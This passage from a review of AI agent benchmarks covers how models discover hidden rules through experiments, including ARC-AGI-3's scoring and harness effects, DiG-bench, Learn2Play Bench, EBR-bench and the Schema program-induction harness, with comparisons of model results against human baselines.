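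Wu and colleagues read the transcripts and found that unsuccessful models often settled on one family of hypotheses too early. In one task, the function moves the alphabetically lowest letter of a string forward by one place in the alphabet, the second lowest by two, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings whose letters were already in alphabetical order and concluded that the shift depended on a letter's position from the left. Both rules turn ace into beh, but the true rule turns eca into heb, while GPT-4.1's rule turns it into fed.

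GPT-4.1 eventually submitted a string in reverse alphabetical order but did not detect that the answer contradicted its rule. An incompatible test helps only if the agent compares the result with its prediction.

More data did not help GPT-4.1 on this task either. It guessed the function from the initial examples alone in 13 of 200 attempts. In ten longer runs without the scratchpad, it succeeded once, again before making any queries. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data itself was harmful, since the model no longer had notes in which to carry old ideas forward. This is plausible if GPT-4.1 kept choosing sorted strings, because each one would have supported both the wrong rule and the right one.

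### Six kinds of hidden system

The *Oracle* benchmark tests 19 models on a wider range of hidden systems. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*. The benchmark has 96 instances, 51 easy and 45 hard. After a fixed number of queries, the model has to predict outputs for new inputs, solve a puzzle or play against an opponent.

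The next table gives the accuracy of the best model and of university students after ten queries. The students tried only two to five instances in some categories.

| Hidden system | One query | Best model, easy (%) | Best model, hard (%) | People, easy (%) | People, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Set an input and read variables while it runs | 78 | 53 | 96 | 3 |
| Logic circuit | Set the input wires and read every gate | 70 | 47 | 67 | 67 |
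| Mechanical system | Choose a time and read the objects' positions | 62 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Cipher | Submit a text and read its encryption | 64 | 0 | 100 | 67 |
| Puzzle | Make a guess or comparison | 83 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Game opponent | Play one full game | 79 | 35 | 88 | 65 |

OpenAI's o3 came first in five of the six categories with ten queries, and in four with twenty. It averaged over 70% on most of the easy systems, but below 40% on some of the hard ones. These results date from July and August 2025, and the models could not run code. The score of zero for hard ciphers is based on three instances. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8%.

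Yin and colleagues conclude that the models can't plan their exploration or adapt it to what they learn. Their main evidence is an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini on circuits and ciphers. The models scored nearly the same whether they saw each answer immediately or had to make all their queries before seeing any answers, which suggests that they did not use early answers to choose better queries.

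But this would also happen if a fixed plan were close to optimal. In the circuit example that Yin and colleagues criticise, o4-mini switches on one input wire at a time and scores zero. Yet in their own analysis of the minimum number of queries, they recommend almost the same procedure, with a few extra queries for deep circuits. The failure may therefore have more to do with how o4-mini interpreted the answers than with its choice of queries.

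The diagnosis fits the ciphers better. A single query containing every letter of the alphabet solves a simple substitution cipher, yet leading models often used all their queries on single characters. Reminding them to reflect on earlier answers and explore efficiently did not consistently help. On hard ciphers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 8% to 14%, but o3's fell from 15% to 3%.

In the mechanical systems, doubling the number of queries and allowing a second attempt at each answer barely changed the models' scores. Yin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' poor calculation. An agent that could run code would be less likely to have this problem.

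### Familiar and altered laws

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries an agent needs. Suppose it has to find how the force between two objects depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them. From physics, it expects a formula of the form

F = C m₁ᵃ m₂ᵇ rᶜ

Four error-free measurements are then enough, an initial one and three more, each taken after doubling one of the three quantities. If doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, c is −2, as in Newton's law of gravity. An agent that also takes the exponents from Newton's law needs only one measurement, to find the constant C.

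That shortcut fails if someone has changed the law. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) altered known laws to create *NewtonBench*, a set of 324 tasks from 12 areas of physics. They changed exponents, for example, while keeping the units consistent. In some tasks the agent measures the law directly. In others, the law is part of a simple or complex system, and the agent knows the system's other equations. The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent finds a formula with the right structure, whatever the values of its constants.

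If an altered force had c = −1.5, doubling the distance would leave 35% of the force, instead of the 25% expected from the textbook value of −2. One measurement would reveal the difference, but an agent that trusts the textbook may not make it. Suppose the agent considers only these two exponents and is 99% sure of −2. The expected information gain from doubling the distance is only 0.08 bits, so even an agent that calculates perfectly may prefer a different query. If the agent never considers −1.5, the gain it calculates is zero.

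According to PaperNotes' online summary of *NewtonBench*, GPT-5 did best, finding 75.9% of the laws overall but 40.3% in complex systems. The stronger models did worse when they could run code. *Explore, Then Commit* (Mandve and Fernando, 2026) reports that *NewtonBench* links some of these failures to agents exploiting an early hypothesis. An agent with a code tool can start fitting constants to its first formula when it should still be checking whether the formula is right.

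An agent in *NewtonBench* still gets a lot of help from physics, since it knows which quantities may matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that interactive physics tests leave out the conceptual part of discovery because they use known variables and familiar laws with changed parameters. In its own tests, agents place test particles in worlds with unusual force laws and have to work out how the particles move.

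Early examples can have a similar effect to textbook knowledge. Piriyakulkij and colleagues model a study in which people see numbers from an unknown category. If participants see 30, 31 and 33 first, they infer something like "numbers around 30", and stick to it after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end, they infer "multiples of three" and ignore 31, the only number that doesn't fit. Both groups see the same seven numbers, so the order shouldn't matter.

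Without prior knowledge, however, the search for a hypothesis becomes enormous. In another experiment, Piriyakulkij and colleagues modelled how people learn 250 rules for transforming lists. Their method, in which a language model suggested five hypotheses at a time, matched human accuracy much more closely than an older program that searched 500,000. The language model's training lets it start with the kinds of rules people use, which helps as long as the hidden rule is one of them.

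### When to stop querying

An agent should commit to its hypothesis when another query would cost more than it would add to the expected reward. Suppose a right answer is worth $100, a wrong one is worth nothing, and the agent is 90% sure. A query certain to reveal the true rule would raise the expected reward from $90 to $100, so the agent should pay up to $10 for it, and less for a query that might leave it in doubt.

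It is hard for an agent to know whether "90% sure" is justified, because it can only compare the rules it has thought of. Four measurements determine a cubic exactly, but infinitely many higher-degree polynomials also fit them. Gemini 3 Pro took little risk by proposing its cubic after four queries, because *BBQ-Bench* lets a model continue after a wrong prediction. If the model had been allowed only one guess, it would have been wise to test the cubic's prediction with a fifth query first.

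In *WILT*, models gained nothing by leaving tests unused, so they had no good reason to stop while still in doubt. Yet o1-preview used only about 8 of its 30 tests on average and solved 12 of the 50 rules, while o1-mini used 12 tests and solved 13 rules. Banatt and colleagues believe both would have done better with more evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 16 tests and solved 14 rules, but a lead of one or two rules could easily be chance. Mistral Large 2 used almost 27 tests and solved 11 rules.

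Results from the blicket experiments are also mixed. DeepSeek's reasoning model and o4-mini used few tests in their successful AND runs and failed most of the others, which may mean they tended to stop too soon. But Gemini 2.5 Flash ran nearly 14 tests in its successful runs and still solved fewer than half of the AND problems. GX-Chen and colleagues found that agents that stopped earlier were more accurate overall. They take this as a sign that models are good at judging when they have explored enough, although better agents may simply need fewer steps. In *AdaExploreBench*, scores also did not rise when the harness required more probes.

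None of these studies varies when a model stops while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would take the runs in which a model was about to commit to an answer, make half of them continue for five more queries, and compare the final answers. *Oracle* can't show whether a model stops at the right time, because every model has to use its full budget. The number task of Jhaveri and colleagues can't show this either, because a model gets credit for a correct guess even if it later abandons it.

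Mandve and Fernando tried to prevent early commitment by separating exploration from the final answer. First, a program varies one input at a time and estimates how the output depends on each. The language model then proposes up to five formulas, and the program chooses further measurements. Finally, the model receives the data and any draft formula in a fresh context and writes the law without making new measurements. Mandve and Fernando compared this procedure with ordinary agents on 12 altered laws from *NewtonBench*. The results below are for the medium difficulty level with a code tool.

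| Model and procedure | Measurements per task | Laws found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, ordinary agent | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, separate stages | 8.6 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4.1, ordinary agent | 43.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1, separate stages | 8.9 | 43.1 |

The new procedure found more laws with far fewer measurements, although GPT-4.1's gain in laws found is too small to be reliable. The ordinary agents evidently had problems other than a lack of data. But separating the stages may not be the main reason for the improvement, because the program also gave the model estimated exponents, which the ordinary agents had to work out themselves, and limited the size of each batch of measurements. Choosing measurements on which the proposed formulas disagreed led to about as many correct laws as choosing them at random.

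## Discovering the rules of unfamiliar games

An agent in *NewtonBench* knows that there is a law to find and which quantities it can measure. Someone who starts an unfamiliar game without instructions doesn't even know what counts as winning. They also have to experiment while playing, so each query is a move that may reveal a rule, bring them closer to the goal or waste a life.

### Games on a coloured grid

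The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 such games, in March 2026. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last action or select a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Models receive the grid as text and learn from a short prompt that they are playing a game and should try to win.

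Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine new rules with ones the player has already encountered. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and simple physics. They also tested random play on every game. Pressing keys at random has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level of the game ls20, but it should almost never solve later levels.

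The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 others, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and official model scores come from this set. It keeps the last 55 for a competition.

### How the score works

A player could eventually win some levels by trying everything. In a preview competition in 2025, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and then exploring as many as it could. To discourage this, the score compares an agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the formula for one completed level:

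level score = (h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the agent took, and h is the median number taken by people who completed the level. With an even number of people, h is the larger of the two middle values. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number.

Suppose an agent plays a game with six levels and fails the last one.

| Level | Human baseline (actions) | Agent (actions) | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
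|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 5 | 3.20 |
| 6 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 7.23 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 34.4%. An agent can therefore solve five of six levels and still get about a third of the points. Without the squaring, the same play would have scored 48%.

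Because of the weights, experimenting on early levels lowers the score only slightly. If the agent had used 50 actions on level 1 instead of 10, its game score would have fallen by less than five points, and it might have learned enough to save many actions later. The human baseline includes people's own experiments, so an agent that explores about as much as they do loses no points. However, the models don't know how they will be scored, so they can't plan around the weights.

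Official runs end a level when the agent has used five times the baseline. A level it completes just before the cutoff is worth only 4%, so a higher limit would barely change the scores.

### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. The table shows the main official results since then. Its two right-hand columns are for different harnesses, Standard and Provider Adapter.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
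|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the Standard scores for October and November in *ARC Prize 2026*, after the foundation announced its annual results in December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but it was presumably the Provider Adapter, since the Standard score is much lower.

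Models could infer rules from fixed examples well before they could play these games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test that uses fixed examples, in the same month that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Some smaller models still have this gap. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The gap is probably due partly to models having to find the evidence and the goal themselves, and partly to the harness.

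### What the harness lets a model remember

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long conversation with a summary.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so the start of the level could disappear before the model reached the end. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping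 old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard, cost in $1,000s | Provider Adapter, cost in $1,000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
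| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |

With the Standard harness, Astra did much better when it reasoned more before each action. It probably had to work out much of the game again from its notes every time. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference. Reasoning more before each action also cost less overall, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions.

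TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", which complicates this explanation. A model that does little or no private reasoning has little to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from the longer record of the game. Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize has published scores with only one of the two settings, which would show how much each contributes.

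The gap is strong evidence that Astra could discover the rules of nearly all these games and that its lower score reflects trouble retaining what it had learned. Menaged and colleagues' tests on hidden automata may understate the models' ability for the same reason.

Comparisons between models also depend on the harness. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compare GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. The fair comparison is between their Standard scores, 62.7% and 7.8%. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter. The Standard harness may favour models that are good at writing notes for themselves, while each provider's adapter works a little differently. Chollet acknowledges this "potential parity issue", as The Decoder reported, but accepts general settings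 that any customer can use if the tester states them and their cost.

### Rules written as symbols

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, writing the mechanics as logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces part of an example from the game s5i5. Astra's notes, which begin "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1", record the level, the orientation of a hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and which control performed which operation.

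Such notation helps a player with limited memory because a line of symbols can replace dozens of grids. A precise rule also makes a prediction that the next move can refute, whereas a vague one such as "the lever moves things" would fit almost any outcome.

It is less clear how much the notation contributes to Astra's success. Astra's notes may be good because it already understands the game. We could test this by giving the notes to a weaker model and letting it play the remaining levels. Marcus, who has long argued that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, welcomes the finding but asks how robust the ability is outside these games.

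### Text games that reward experiments

The 70 games in *DiG-bench*, published in August 2026, also hide their rules and goals. They use short strings instead of large grids, so players don't need to interpret a picture. Most have fewer than ten possible actions, each a single character. A game has between 1 and 16 levels, and a player who runs out of steps on a level loses a life.

The rules are often stranger than those of the string machine. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, characters called Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them.

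Many games also have a *creative mode*, a separate area for experiments in which steps don't count towards the level's limit. Battleday and colleagues illustrate its use with the game P-21, in which the player can activate an object to build a bridge over a barrier. On the third level, the barrier is too wide for the bridge. The player enters creative mode and discovers that activating the object while standing on the symbol ~ makes the bridge three times as long. By then the level can no longer be won, so the player lets the steps run out, starts the level again, and carries the ~ to the barrier.

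None of those experiments brought the player closer to the level's exit, and ARC-AGI-3's scoring would have penalised similar ones. *DiG-bench* therefore counts only wins. On levels that both Gemini 3.1 Pro and people completed, Gemini averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. But these were mostly levels that were manageable for Gemini, so the averages don't measure how efficiently it explores harder ones.

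The researchers divided the games into seven tiers according to how hard models found them. At least one person won each game on a first attempt. Eight models played all 70 games with the basic harness. Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50, and Qwen 3.6 27B won one. The next table combines the models' results by taking the best one for each game.

| Tiers | Games | Won by at least one person | Best result among eight models |
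|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 6 and 7 | 20 | 20 | 9 |

Opus 5 must have won at least 41 of the 50 easier games, because at most nine of its wins can have come from the top two tiers. The steep fall between the rows is partly due to the researchers sorting the games by how hard models found them, which meant models were bound to do worst in the top tiers. It is more informative that people won all 20 of the hardest games, although this compares the pooled results of an unspecified number of people with those of eight models that mostly had one try each.

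Five agents with more elaborate harnesses, including Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, played only the top two tiers. Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 did no better with these harnesses than with the basic one. This is compatible with the harness's large effect on ARC-AGI-3, because the basic harness here already keeps what ARC's Standard harness discards. Cost limits may also have lowered some scores. The researchers stopped 5 of Fable 5's 20 runs at the $200-per-game limit and counted them as losses.

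### Giving the model the rules

To separate discovering a game's rules from playing it, Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, but no advice on strategy.

Gemini won 69 of the 70 games with a description of the rules and 18 without it. In the remaining game, it completed seven of eight levels with the description and two without. It also almost stopped using creative mode when it had the description, as we would expect if it had been using the mode to find the rules. So Gemini could play nearly every game once it knew the rules, and in at least 51 games it failed to win without the description because it had not discovered them.

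"Discovery" still covers several abilities. Gemini may have run the wrong experiments, or it may have run good ones and drawn the wrong conclusions. Giving it the full record of a successful player's moves, but not the rules, would help to tell these apart, as a yoked comparison does. The description also revealed the goal. Gemini may have failed some of the 51 games because it hadn't worked out the goal, even if it had worked out how everything moved. Rerunning the games and giving Gemini only the winning condition would measure this.

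The researchers used only Gemini 3.1 Pro for this comparison. Opus 5's 20 losses could have a different mix of causes, because they mostly came from harder games.

### Is the grid part of the problem?

Battleday and colleagues argue that ARC-AGI-3 partly tests the ability to interpret pictures. To support this, they rewrote five of its public games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of these versions. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal. The same model had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in March.

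Much else differed between those tests. The rewritten games came from the easier public set, their rules were not exactly the same, and the *DiG-bench* harness preserved Gemini's reasoning. The foundation's own tests also count against this explanation. On a variant of the public game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University that let it search its history with code, so it evidently could read that grid. But on the game bp35, it scored 0% in both conditions. Newer models seem to have little trouble with grids, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the original format.

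### Practice, computation and the human baseline

Once a game is public, a model can learn its rules in training and win without discovering anything. To show how little a score on the public games may mean, the ARC Prize Foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Official rankings therefore exclude all public scores, including the 99% that Zeng and colleagues' *Schema* harness reached legitimately.

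Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising their exact rules, but it can still practise on thousands of similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that models had practised on tasks similar to those in its earlier tests. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Gemini 3 correctly referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not explained the colour code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones. Battleday and colleagues speculate that recent models do well at short games because developers train them on a vast range of interactive environments.

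Practice of that kind may produce a real ability to investigate new games, but we can't assume it extends to very different systems. Prime Agent, an agent that runs Opus 5, scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the hardest *DiG-bench* tiers it did no better than Opus 5 with the basic harness.

ARC-AGI-3's action count also excludes computation. An agent that checks a thousand possible rules against its record before a move gets the same score as one that makes the same move immediately. The count is a reasonable measure of how well an agent uses queries, and it suits problems in which experiments take far more resources than thinking, but it doesn't measure total cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or less than $20 per game.

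Finally, the human baseline is higher than a typical person's performance. The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco and kept only games that at least two people had completed, usually out of about ten. This selection guarantees that people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person does not solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game completed. All ten players finished the game r11l, while 2 of 14 finished bp35.

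The baseline for each level counts only people who completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra outscored the average tester even with the Standard harness, and did so on harder games. With stronger memory, it used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

Battleday and colleagues recruited human players for *DiG-bench* through academic contacts and puzzle-solving communities. Some players spent more than an hour on a game. The researchers used these players only to confirm that each game was winnable, and did not report how many people failed. Their human result is the best performance on each game by people who enjoy such puzzles, so a model could fall well short of it and still beat most people.

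## Recording what has been learned and acting on it

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on what information its harness retained. Retention matters for any agent that investigates a system for long enough, because the answers eventually outgrow its context. In MazeBench, a large three-dimensional maze full of puzzles, one agent took 27,819 actions, and its harness had to summarise the context at least 35 times.

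An agent can store what it has found as a raw history, a prose summary or a program. For the string machine, the raw history is the list of twelve strings with their answers. A prose summary might read "a's help and b's hurt". A program could be the single line `s.count('a') > s.count('b')`.

The raw history loses nothing, so an agent that gives up one hypothesis can test the next against the old answers. But the model has to reread the history each time it uses it, and a long one may not fit in its context window. The summary is short, but the agent can't tell from it whether the machine accepts abba, and can't check it against evidence it no longer has. The program gives a definite answer for every string, and a computer can instantly compare it with all twelve old answers. But the agent must commit to an exact rule to write the program, and still needs the raw history to check it.

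### Raw histories against summaries

*Learn2Play Bench* compares several ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. Many of its 20 text games have rules that contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not. An agent plays each of the five hardest games ten times and the others five times. A score of 100 is the best possible result or, in some games, an estimate of it.

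The researchers tested three models with six kinds of memory. Reflexion and ReasoningBank write short lessons after each attempt. EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that extracts the game's state. Agent Workflow Memory stores sequences of steps, but only from successful attempts. The table shows the average score over all attempts.

| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
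|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | 36.6 | 30.5 |
| Full record of actions and feedback | 48.0 | 48.2 | 37.3 |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | 40.4 | 48.8 | 34.4 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 40.1 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 48.0 | 51.3 | 31.8 |
| Successful sequences (Agent Workflow Memory) | 37.0 | 37.8 | 28.9 |

Kimi K3 did clearly better with the full record than with written lessons. With Opus 5, EvoTest beat the full record by three points, but this could be chance, since each figure rests on three trials per game. The ranking also changes if we count only the best attempt in each trial. Reflexion then has the highest average across the three models (60.0), and the full record comes third (57.6). The full record is therefore a strong baseline that more elaborate methods often fail to beat, but it isn't always the best choice.

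Using the full record can also be expensive. With Opus 5, an attempt cost about $3.09 with the full record and $0.79 with Reflexion, and the average scores were nearly the same.

The researchers suggest that summaries do harm when they turn thin evidence into a firm rule. In the game GemForge, players combine ingredients into gems and then combine gems into more valuable ones. One agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 had fused two gems only once, jade with opal, and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited fusing any gems of the second or third tier. This ruled out many untried combinations, including one that would have worked, and the agent's score stayed at 83 for the last three attempts.

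However, an agent with access to its earlier attempts made much the same mistake. It ran Opus 5 in OpenCode, a coding harness that keeps earlier attempts in the session as far as the context allows. After one failed fusion, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, when 791 were possible. A model with the raw history can notice that a rule rests on a single failure, but only if it checks.

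OpenCode lets the model decide when to review old feedback or run a calculation, which evidently helps only models that can manage their own records. Opus 5 averaged 53.8 with OpenCode and Kimi K3 averaged 50.2, both higher than with any of the six memory methods. GPT-5 Mini averaged only 22.3, less than when it kept nothing between attempts.

### Remembering why something worked

Half of the games in *Learn2Play Bench* change their characters, objects or layout between attempts but keep the same rules. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay fixed while the menu changes. In three of its five attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Opus 5 compared the accepted and rejected dishes, worked out a rule based on five of their features, and applied it to each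 new menu.

To measure the effect of such changes, the researchers also ran these games with nothing changed between attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when everything stayed the same and by 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement fell less, from 4.1 points to 3.5. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 had learned which objects on a desk go with which preferences, so it could often choose well immediately. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored less than half as much.

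College students played the same games, with 21 to 30 people per game. The best player's best attempt at each game scored 84.3 on average across the games. The top agent, Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, averaged 81.8. But the human score comes from the best player, chosen after the fact, while the agent's score is averaged over three trials. The average participant scored 43.6, and ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode scored higher. Only the agents were allowed to use code.

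The researchers also found that the best human players varied their strategies more than agents did. After an attempt that went worse than the one before, these players immediately set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. However, the comparison used the three players with the highest peak scores in each game, which favours people who set new personal bests.

### How well models keep their own notes

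Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests note-taking over a longer period. The agent repeatedly plays the opening part of an obscure board game, which takes an experienced person two to four hours, and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. It has to discover what counts as an objective and which strategies work, but it doesn't have to find hidden rules, because it receives the rulebook. The harness summarises the context when it gets too long, so the agent can reliably keep specific facts only by writing them in its notes.

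In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that scores stayed flat even over 30 playthroughs. An outside audit that month found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. By October, however, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in one setting when it had ten playthroughs instead of two, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch AI observes that more capable models also take better notes, although they may be better at using them.

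The best point at which to replace a raw history with a summary depends on the model. In August, Epoch AI compared two limits on how much text could accumulate before the harness summarised it: 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and about 90% of the model's maximum. With the larger limit, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points higher, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points lower.

### Writing the rule as a program

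Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues described in a September 2026 paper, keeps both a raw history and a program. They call the method *interactive program induction*, because the agent infers a program from examples and chooses the actions that produce them. One example is the ARC-AGI-3 game ls20, in which the player must carry a symbol to a goal before running out of energy, and the symbol must match the goal's shape and colour.

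The agent begins by writing its hypothesis as a program P, which has the form

(predicted next observation, new internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action)

The internal state holds whatever the agent needs to remember but can't currently see, such as the kind of floor under the player. The agent decides how to represent the objects on the screen as well as which rules govern them.

The harness then replays the history by running P on every recorded action and comparing the prediction with what happened. On the third level of ls20, P predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The replay showed that P predicted 138 of 139 recorded steps correctly and identified the one it got wrong. The agent added a rule for the tile that changes colours and ran the replay again, and all 139 steps matched. Replaying the whole history matters because a change that fixes the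 latest error can break a prediction that used to be right.

Once the program fits, the agent can search inside it for a plan. The agent specifies a goal, and the harness tries sequences of actions in the program, without using any actions in the game. On this level, the search found a 15-step solution after examining 795 different states. The goal can also be to set up an experiment, such as by reaching a spot where the agent can test an uncertain rule.

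Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the program's prediction. As long as they agree, it continues without calling the model. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and reports the mismatch to the agent.

The second level of ls20 shows why a plan should stop once an observation contradicts it. Yellow stations refill the player's energy, but each works only once. In a run without the automatic stop, Claude Opus 4.8 committed to a 43-action plan that relied on the stations being reusable. The first action showed that they were not, because the station vanished when the player left it. The harness carried out the other 42 actions anyway, including a return to the empty spot, and the player ran out of energy.

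### Schema's results on ARC-AGI-3

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with each model's usual coding harness (Claude Code for Claude models and Codex for GPT models). The scores use ARC-AGI-3's measure of efficiency relative to people.

| Model | Coding harness (%) | Schema (%) | Games won with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7 | 99.2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3 | 96.7 | 25 |
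| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4 | 91.8 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4 | 86.1 | 22 |

With Schema, Fable 5 completed all 183 levels using 57% as many actions as the human baseline. It took fewer actions than the baseline on 163 of those levels.

The coding harnesses already let the models keep notes and run code, so Fable 5 could have written a simulator of each game with those harnesses too. The improvement must therefore come from Schema's additions, which are a workspace organised around one program, ready-made tools for replay and search, and the automatic stop. To find out which of these matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions.

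| Version of Schema | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| Prose description instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No replay of the history | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| No stop at a wrong prediction | 52.4 |

Every removal lowered the score, but we should be careful about ranking the parts. In the main test, Opus 4.8 averaged 84.8% on the same ten games with the complete harness, 12 points more than it did with the complete harness in this test. The limit of 2,000 actions per game doesn't explain the difference, because in the main test the model never needed more than 956 actions to reach the last level it completed. Since two sets of runs with the same harness differed by 12 points, the 11-point drop without replay could be mostly chance. The evidence is strongest for the automatic stop, because removing it lowered the score by more than 20 points.

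Individual games make the other effects easier to believe. In one, the player fits pieces together while one of them grows. Opus 4.8 needed 1,219 actions to complete the fifth level when it described the rules in prose, but 279 when it wrote them as a program, which let it have a computer list the possible arrangements. In another game, about mirrors and reflections, an agent without replay changed its program to fix a problem on the third level. The new version got only 1 of 16 recorded steps from the first level right, down from all 16, and nothing alerted the agent to the errors.

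Zeng and colleagues built Schema and ran these tests themselves, on games that anyone can inspect. The models are unlikely to have memorised the games, because their training data ended before ARC-AGI-3 was released. But developers who can see the games can adjust a harness to suit them, even without meaning to, and Schema has no official score on the private games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the private games with a harness that has none of Schema's tools, which suggests that newer models need those tools less.

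### Other games and longer runs

The same tools worked in two other settings, which makes it less likely that the researchers had merely tuned Schema to ARC-AGI-3. On the 21 public games of *DiG-bench*, they compared Schema with the basic harness, using GPT-6 Astra for both.

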